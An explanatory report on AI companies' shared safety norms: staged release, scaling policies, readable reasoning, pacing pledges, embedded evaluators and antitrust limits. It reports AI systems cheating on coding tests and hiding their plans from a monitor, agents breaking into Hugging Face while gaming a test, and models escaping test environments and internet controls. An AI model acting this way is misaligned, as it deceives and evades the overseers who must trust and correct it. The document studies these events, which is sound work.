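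## Which safety norms have AI companies shared, and have they held?

AI companies have shared some rules of restraint since 2019. They have released powerful models in stages, published in advance which dangers would make them stop, and avoided training that might teach a model to hide its reasoning. In 2026 several also promised to pace development and let outsiders monitor this. These rules are social norms in Bicchieri's sense only if companies follow them partly because they expect one another to, and expect blame if they don't. The times when a rival pulled ahead are the most informative, because keeping a rule then required a sacrifice.

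### Holding models back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version about a twelfth of that size because it worried that people would use the full model for spam, impersonation and false news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Laboratories had rarely withheld a model for such reasons, so the decision drew much attention, and some researchers dismissed it as publicity. By August two recent Brown University graduates had used about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing to build their own version of the full model, and had released it. OpenAI's decision had therefore delayed public access to a model of that kind by about six months.

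Others held models back too, for mixed reasons. Google kept its conversational models in-house until after ChatGPT appeared. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through a service it controlled, which let it cut off users who misused the model and charge for access.

The practice of restricting access to new models weakened when competitors ignored it. OpenAI put users of its image generator DALL-E 2 on a waiting list in April 2022. In August the start-up Stability AI let anyone download a comparable model, and five weeks later OpenAI dropped the waiting list, crediting better safety systems. Meta restricted its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023. The model leaked within about a week, and Meta made the next version free to download for almost everyone that July.

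Secrecy about methods has lasted longer. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training data, citing both competition and safety. Companies have kept this norm partly because it also protects their business.

Staged release returned in 2026 for models that are good at breaking into computers. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, to find and fix software weaknesses, and within weeks OpenAI offered a cybersecurity model to vetted users. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary system that would let the government examine leading models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The danger is easier to demonstrate than it was with GPT-2, and a delay gives defenders time to fix specific flaws.

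### Promising in advance to stop

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into levels of danger, listed the safeguards each level required, and committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The nonprofit METR had been developing the idea. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

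Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries promised to publish frameworks of their own before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. Anthropic's policy had given them a format to copy, and the summit gave them a deadline and made their promises public. By March 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published policies. Musk's company xAI had produced only a draft, and it published the final version about three months after its own deadline.

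The frameworks did affect how companies acted. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards its policy required, including filters that block dangerous answers. OpenAI took a similar precaution with a new product in July. But about a week before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard to exclude some insider threats. Google took about three weeks to publish a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro after releasing it in March 2025, although as a Seoul signatory it had promised openness.

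The companies also wrote exceptions into their policies. Mengesha points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without such safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, but promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than that developer.

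A clause like this is sensible for a company in a stag hunt, where a company that is careful alone ends up worse off. But if five companies each keep a safeguard only as long as all the others do, one defection releases the other four. If each tolerates a single defector, two defections release the other three. Mengesha thinks the clause relaxes commitments, and would prefer that companies tell one another in advance how they would respond to a danger. He cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people stopped contributing when they were unsure where the catastrophic threshold lay, even though they preferred the cooperative outcome. AI companies are at least as unsure where their own thresholds lie.

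In February 2026 Anthropic, which had started the practice, rewrote its policy and dropped its most demanding promise, to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. That does little to reassure rivals in a close race, when reassurance would matter most.

Anthropic now relies more on regular public reports about its models' risks, which outsiders can check better than the original pledge. When METR reviewed a pilot report in 2025, Anthropic gave it unredacted internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees. Crowell & Moring also describe a wave of state laws that require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents and, in Illinois, to undergo safety audits. So although the companies' promise to stop, which was always voluntary, has weakened,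 publishing a framework is becoming a legal duty in parts of the United States.

### Keeping the model's reasoning readable

A reasoning model writes out steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. A person or a second model can read these steps for signs of cheating or deception. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it said it wanted to avoid training the chain of thought on company policy so that it could see what the model was thinking. OpenAI also hid the full text from users, partly to keep competitors from learning from it.

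An experiment OpenAI published in March 2025 showed why such training might be a mistake. A model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem, and a monitor could catch it because the model wrote down its plan. When the researchers penalized the model for writing such plans, it kept cheating but stopped writing them down.

In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, government institutes and universities published a joint paper, led by Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The paper called AI models' readable reasoning a fragile opportunity and asked developers to measure how well they could monitor it and weigh this when deciding how to train a model. The request was easy to accept because it required little of developers, came with a striking experiment and had supporters inside each of the main competitors. The next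 month OpenAI said it had put no direct training pressure on the reasoning of its new downloadable models.

A model's reasoning can become less informative even if the company keeps to the rule. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes used words such as "watchers" and "disclaim" in ways that were hard to interpret during their tests. Companies can also break the rule by accident. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the reasoning of some models, including Claude Mythos Preview, to the code that scored their answers during part of their training. However, in tests published in December 2025, OpenAI found little sign that the amount of reinforcement learning then in use had made reasoning harder to monitor.

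Outsiders would probably not have learned of Anthropic's error if the company had not disclosed it. They have since gained more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies let METR study their most capable internal models, including the unedited chains of thought, but the companies decided which private information METR could publish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a project inside OpenAI that will examine, among other things, whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect an attempt to undermine its developers' control.

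This norm has faced less pressure than the other three because no rival has yet gained an obvious advantage by ignoring it. The pressure would increase if a model performed much better because it reasoned in a form people can't read.

### From a letter to a pledge

In July 2026 employees of AI companies circulated an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed it. They wanted Washington to back joint work with other countries on the means of pacing AI, so they were not asking for an immediate slowdown.

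The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts that Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had escaped from test environments and got into outside organizations' systems. Both companies responded by pausing some of their work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after an agent got past its internet controls, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools.

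These pauses delayed the companies, and neither company waited for the other. Each was responding to its own accidents, so the pauses are evidence that companies will stop to fix a known fault, but not that competitors can hold back together when nothing has gone wrong.

On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same day to match that commitment, and the heads of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI expressed support.

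The evaluators became the proposal's focal point. A company could commit to them on its own, at moderate cost and without a treaty, whereas no one had defined the right pace. They would also help with pacing by making it harder for a rival to race in secret.

### Employee-like access

OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. An embedded evaluator goes further by watching a model during training, following decisions about it, and talking to the people making those decisions.

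Within a week, more than 100 researchers and other specialists had signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on what would make embedded evaluation credible, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for evaluators who keep full editorial control, disclose the limits of their access and have no other significant business with the company. On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. Tom's Guide points out that Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic would also pay for the work. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

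The hardest bargaining was over publication. Amodei had said evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). The companies feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve whole reports. By October 8 Anthropic had apparently softened its position.

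A week later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The largest differences are between METR's terms at Anthropic, reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and Apollo's terms at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

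| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with company hardware and office space | Six people for four months |
| Access | About what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records needed for four questions about subversion |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
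| What employees say | Not specified in CNA's account | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof to publish it |

Anthropic has come fairly close to keeping its promise, but so far with only one evaluator, METR. SecureBio, which reviews Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, has a narrower assignment and must get approval before publishing.

OpenAI's arrangements are further from what Altman pledged. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation, so an employee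 who wanted to report a problem might well stay silent. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

OpenAI had also fired three employees who worked on safety. One was Korbak, who had co-led the paper on readable reasoning and been the technical contact for two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

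Mowshowitz is more positive about the programme than Korbak, although he agrees that it falls short. He considers the four groups well chosen and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far and can set its own priorities within it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether the company's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. These projects are useful, but a group with a fixed question and a few weeks is less likely to find unexpected problems.

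### The White House accord

OpenAI presented its programme as supporting a different commitment, the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29. It calls for internal controls on dangerous capabilities, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

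None of the four measures limits how fast a company develops AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Requiring an "independent external auditor" is also looser than requiring an evaluator with an employee's access. A company that had promised more in September could measure itself against the accord instead and claim to have kept its word.

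The accord did bring in companies that had announced no evaluators of their own, and its signatories later agreed to deadlines. After a meeting on December 3, the White House said they had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). They would also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline, but the companies choose the auditors and write the standards.

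### Does pacing protect incumbents?

Some critics think the leading companies support pacing because it would protect their position. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting corporations use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts. Plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits alleging that the companies coordinated, and Crowell & Moring thinks the signatories' promise to meet regularly and set standards may raise further antitrust concerns.

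The charge is strongest against rules that would bind everyone. If a safety programme costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a company with $100 million spends 20%. The big companies would also have had years to shape the rules. A joint slowdown would let the leaders spread out their training costs while their existing products kept selling.

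The objection that companies back safety rules to burden newcomers is much weaker against what companies have done so far. A company that pauses alone, or gives outsiders access to its secrets, puts no burden on newcomers and gives them time to catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses loses some of its lead while it waits for either safety or its rival to catch up. Self-interest also doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, because a company could be right about the risk and still prefer the remedy that suits it. A fair test of a proposed rule is whether it would slow the company proposing it at least as much as its smaller rivals.

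### Conduct or words?

On a sceptical reading, companies make these promises when they require little sacrifice and drop them when rivals advance. Companies dropped waiting lists and restricted downloads within months once others offered open access, and Anthropic made its pledge to pause depend on the size of its lead. OpenAI scaled back its promise of employee-like access in about two months. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents of lost control and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), but no court has tested those claims yet.

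That reading doesn't easily explain why companies acted to their own disadvantage when no law required it. They delayed training runs, released models with filters that annoyed some customers, and gave evaluators internal evidence that could embarrass them. People also treated shortfalls as breaches. Former employees, evaluators and journalists held OpenAI to the exact words of Altman's pledge, and Anthropic changed its terms during a public argument over editorial control. Bicchieri's account of norms requires this kind of disapproval. But the FTC was investigating both companies at the time, so fear of regulators could explain some of this behaviour.

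Companies have kept promises to publish and to let outsiders inspect their work more reliably than promises to pause. A safety report takes about the same effort whatever competitors do, whereas a pause puts a company further behind with every model a rival releases. The record may slightly understate how well companies have kept promises to pause, because a model that one of them quietly delayed would leave no public trace.

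These norms also cover only part of the industry. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic models done in partnership with those companies from 2023 onward, but METR had to examine models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without their involvement. American companies can't reassure one another about a competitor whose work none of them can inspect.

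Apollo's reports may offer the most direct evidence yet about OpenAI's conduct. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something its employees said, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

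## How could the field's choice be steered toward safety?

To get AI companies to keep promises to pause as reliably as they keep promises to publish, one could try to change what they expect of one another, how much they risk by going first, what they can find out about their rivals, or how much they earn by being careful. The first three changes might be enough in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

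### Lines that everyone can recognize

*Schelling points in the AGI policy space*, a forum post, argues that a large group can coordinate only on a policy that stays intact as it passes from person to person. People change a message as they repeat it, often to suit themselves. A listener can tell when someone has added an exception to "Shut it all down", but if the policy is to shut everything down once models show unprompted deception, companies can argue about how much deception counts and who measures it. A ban on training runs above a certain amount of computation has the same problem, according to the post, because nobody can say why the limit shouldn't be ten times larger.

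Compute thresholds have done better than this suggests. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same number in a law that year, and New York followed. The number has no special technical meaning, yet it remained in use after the order was revoked, much as precedent sustains Lewis's conventions. The European Union had meanwhile chosen 10²⁵, so there are two conventional numbers, both powers of ten. This is consistent with the post's claim that a threshold can work once its number has become a focal point. But these laws mostly require reports and safety plans, and developers would have far more reason to fight over a number above which they had to stop.

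The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never be allowed to do. The deadline was easy to remember, but the call gave only examples of red lines and left governments to choose them. Some examples are simple, such as human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping had already agreed on in November 2024 without either giving up anything he wanted. A ban on AI systems that copy themselves without permission is harder to define. Governments would have to decide whether it covers models that could do this or only models that have done it, and whether copying in a company's internal test counts. Leaving such details open probably helped the organizers collect signatures, but it means governments must negotiate them later.

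A line can also be easy to recognize but wrong. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would need about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026, below both thresholds. Lawmakers could keep lowering the number, but each revision would reopen the argument and make the number less obvious. The post gives a more worrying example. "We must beat China" is as easy to repeat as "Shut it all down", and it tends to be self-fulfilling, because the more the United States acts on it, the more reason China has to race.

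Simple lines therefore suit acts that nearly everyone already wants to rule out. For a danger that changes with the technology, it may be better to agree on a procedure, for example by deciding in advance who will revise the threshold and when.

### Pledges that bind only when enough others sign

A company may accept a safety limit but not want to be the first to follow it. It could sign a pledge that takes effect only once a set number of companies have signed.

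Suppose five companies are deciding whether to adopt a costly precaution, with payoffs that extend the earlier example of two laboratories:

| Other companies that adopt | Payoff from adopting | Payoff from skipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |

If a company thinks each rival is 60 percent likely to adopt the precaution, it expects a payoff of 2.4 from adopting and 2.6 from skipping, so it skips. Now suppose all five companies can sign a pledge to adopt it, that the pledge takes effect only if at least four sign, and that nobody adopts the precaution otherwise. Signing then never leaves a company worse off, however little it trusts its rivals. If two or fewer of the others sign, the pledge fails and the company gets 2 whether or not it signs. If three others sign, its signature brings the pledge into force and raises its payoff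 from 2 to 3. If all four others sign, it gets 4 by signing and 3 by staying out.

If the fifth company stays out, the four signatories get 3 each, which is still better than the 2 they started with. The outsider also gets 3, and could get 4 by joining, so it may well sign later.

The result changes if staying out is more profitable. Suppose the outsider earns 5 by taking customers from the other four. Each company would then prefer to be the outsider, and all five may wait for the others to sign. Requiring all five signatures would solve this, since no company could profit by staying out if that made the pledge fail, but it would also let any company that sees little danger block the pledge. If the outsider did so much damage that the four signatories got only 1.5 each, they would be better off with no pledge. The threshold therefore has to be high enough for the signatories to gain even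 if everyone else races.

Governments write some treaties to take effect only once enough countries have joined. The Paris climate agreement, for example, required 55 countries producing at least 55 percent of the world's emissions. AI companies' existing policies tend to contain the reverse condition, which releases a company from a promise when a rival goes ahead without similar safeguards.

A conditional pledge still depends on what companies expect each other to do. A company that expects no more than one other signature gains nothing by signing, so even a small drawback, such as legal fees or bad publicity, could deter it. A neutral party could help by keeping the signatures secret until there were enough for the pledge to take effect. After that, the companies would also have to trust that signatories were keeping the pledge.

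### What rivals can check

Imperfect checks on compliance can still deter cheating. Suppose two laboratories each get a benefit of 4 if both keep a precaution. One that secretly drops it gets 5 if nobody notices, but only 2 if its rival finds out and drops the precaution too. Cheating has no expected advantage once the chance of discovery reaches one in three. Quicker discovery also helps, because it leaves less time to build a secret lead.

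How much outsiders can discover depends on what companies agree to limit. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, Amodei's September 2026 proposal mentions possible limits on the computation used for training, the nature of the training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI.

Computation is the easiest to check, since large data centres are hard to hide and use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could estimate how many chips a company has, but they could not easily tell from outside whether those chips were being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

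An evaluator with access to a company's records could see what kind of training was under way. Amodei compares such an evaluator to the government supervisors who work inside large American banks. Rivals have given each other much less access. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used publicly released models, so neither learned what the other had not made public.

Using AI to improve AI is the hardest to limit. AI systems already write much of the code at these companies, and there is no agreed way to separate ordinary programming help from work that speeds up the next model. Monitoring electricity use also would not reveal a researcher's idea for halving the cost of training.

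Amodei also suggests checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into computers at a certain success rate would have to pass safety tests before its developer went further. Evaluators can prove that a model has such an ability by watching it succeed, but they can't yet prove that it doesn't. A model with the ability may still fail because the evaluators prompted it poorly or because it detected the test. An agreement that depends on a model being harmless is therefore much harder to verify than one that requires a company to run certain tests and publish the results.

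### Making caution pay

Governments and large customers can reduce how much laboratories need to trust each other. In the example of two laboratories, suppose a government buys only from laboratories that adopt the precaution, with contracts worth 1 to each. A laboratory then needs to be only one-third sure that its rival will adopt, down from two-thirds. If the contracts are worth 2, adopting is at least as good as not adopting, whatever the rival does.

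Market access rules work in a similar way. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example of the European rule that made electronics manufacturers switch to lead-free solder. Manufacturers that complied had little to fear from competitors that didn't, because those competitors couldn't sell their products in Europe.

The FRONTIER Act, the leading proposal in Congress, would make some safety work compulsory, including risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the bill as introduced would stop states from adding new duties for developers in these areas, but one of its sponsors now wants to let stronger state laws stand. That change would let states require more caution instead of fixing it at the present level.

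A voluntary rule can gain some legal weight. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that a December 3 Justice Department memo cites the White House accord's call for rigorous internal controls, although the department says it will not be a "general regulator" of AI. A company that ignored the accord might find it harder to defend itself if prosecutors later investigated an accident.

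Liability, or having to pay for the harm one causes, gives companies a reason to be careful but lets them choose how. But companies can't pay more than they have. Suppose skipping a precaution saves $300 million but adds one percentage point to the chance of a $100 billion accident. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the precaution is worth taking. If the company has only $20 billion, though, its expected bill is $200 million, and skipping the precaution looks profitable. Requiring $50 billion of insurance would raise the expected cost to about $500 million, if the insurer priced the risk correctly.

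Insurers also have a reason to inspect. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluates their plants and shares the results within the industry. The companies' mutual insurer considers the institute's ratings when setting premiums. AI insurers have much less experience to go on. No insurer could cover a worldwide catastrophe, so insurance is more promising for serious but limited accidents.

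Conferences and funders play a similar part for researchers. When the NeurIPS conference encouraged authors to submit their code in 2019, the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half to about three-quarters, according to Joelle Pineau and colleagues. Conferences could also ask for safety tests, or reserve space for papers on neglected methods. But sharing code helps authors get cited, so we shouldn't expect a request that only takes up their time to work as quickly. Funders who want to know whether a neglected method could compete might learn more by paying for one large, well-engineered trial than by giving many small grants, since such methods usually haven't been tested at scale.

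### The limits set by antitrust law

Some of these plans might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, which means they don't ask whether a particular agreement did any good. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

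Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks most joint safety work, such as testing one another's models or sharing incident reports, would probably survive the rule of reason. Pauses are riskier because a company that agrees not to develop a model is restricting its output. He examines four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers stop work on similar models after one fails a test for dangerous abilities:

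| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract with one another | Considerable, and possibly illegal *per se* |
| Each developer signs with the same auditor, whose findings about one can stop the others | Uncertain, though objective tests might earn it the rule of reason |
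| A law or regulation requires it | None |

The pledges that require the least trust between companies therefore face the greatest legal obstacles. In the five-company example, signing is safe because each company has to hold back only if the others do, but this condition also makes the pledge an agreement between competitors.

Even public support for an idea can lead to a lawsuit. Six days after Amodei published his essay, subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they claim the companies reached an illegal agreement largely on September 12, when the heads of the other three companies publicly endorsed the essay. The subscribers don't object to any company slowing down by itself. The claim may fail, but it could make executives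 wary of the public statements through which rivals learn that others are willing to slow down.

Felstead suggests several remedies. Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and can spare participants triple damages. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, and he would add a narrow exception to that exclusion for pauses that respond to a specific danger, are open to review and end after a set time. Congress could also exempt the exchange of information about serious AI risks from antitrust law, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015. Federal agencies could replace the guidelines they withdrew in December 2024 with new ones that include a safe harbour for safety research. Finally, companies could describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue.

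Only the first of these would clearly help companies pause together. The agencies' guidance can't stop private plaintiffs like the AI subscribers. The exemption for information has made the most progress. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that by September the annual defence bill included a version by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, which covers loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. But such protection can be temporary. DiMolfetta's (2026) *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill* reports that in November banks, utilities and other industries were asking Congress to extend the cybersecurity law's protections through 2035.

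Most of the antitrust specialists questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a broader exemption, though many would welcome guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for standards that keep competitors out. Another doubted that courts could accept safety as a justification at all, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings.

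Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. That is true when a company can fix a fault in its own product without losing much ground to competitors. It is not true if the companies are in a stag hunt, where each will choose the safer approach only if it expects the others to do the same. OpenAI's position is easier to reconcile with antitrust law. The company says it needs no waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, and those discussions do not appear to cover a general slowdown.

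### Agreeing to agree, but not on what

Even if the law allowed the companies to make any agreement they liked, they might still fail to choose one. Torges, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent extreme suffering, is mainly concerned with future AI systems. These systems could fail to reach a bargain even though each would prefer almost any bargain to a conflict. He thinks the systems' developers face the same problem when they try to prevent such failures.

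For example, two companies might be willing to slow down under either of two rules. A cap on computation would favour the company with more efficient methods, and a cap on the number of new models a year would favour the one with more chips. Suppose each company's payoff is 5 under the rule that suits it, 3 under the other, and 2 if they don't agree. If they choose separately and neither has a reputation for giving in, then in the only equilibrium that treats them alike, each insists on its own rule three-quarters of the time. They then agree only 37.5 percent of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 2.75, less than the 3 it would get under the rule it likes less.

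One company can break a deadlock between two companies by committing first, because the other then does better by following. This works best when one company is clearly ahead. In a close race, both may commit before either sees what the other has done. If they expect to bargain again, each also has a reason to hold out now for better terms later. Using a neutral formula to make the choice may not help, since they can disagree about which formula is fair.

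Torges thinks ignorance can help companies agree. If neither company knows which rule will favour it, each rule is worth 4 on average to both, so they have no reason to quarrel. This is an argument for settling the terms early. AI companies already know a good deal about their own chips and methods, so time may be running out to do this for rules about computation. There may still be time for rules about abilities that no model has yet.

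### Who may choose the line?

A respected outsider could break such a deadlock by suggesting one rule, as the mediator did in Schelling's puzzle about the lost $16. But the suggestion works only if everyone expects the others to accept it, and people are less likely to accept a rule from someone they think has no right to make it.

The leading companies know the technology best. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* says they are working on an industry standards body, and that Altman reportedly told employees the US government could not be relied on to lead. Their smaller competitors are suspicious. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, wrote that the rules "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.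 Gomez has a commercial interest too, but his objection is still valid, because a company choosing between several safe rules will prefer the one that costs it least.

Independent evaluators have less to gain from a particular rule and could propose good measures. But they depend on the companies for access and sometimes for money, and they can't bind a company that refuses to take part.

A legislature can bind that company. It also answers to the public, who would bear much of the risk, and companies that slow down because a law requires it don't violate antitrust law. Congress has been slow to act, but that could change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, although it is still unclear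 what the new majority will do. Congress has little authority over models that Chinese companies develop and use at home, so a line that also covers those models would require an agreement between governments.
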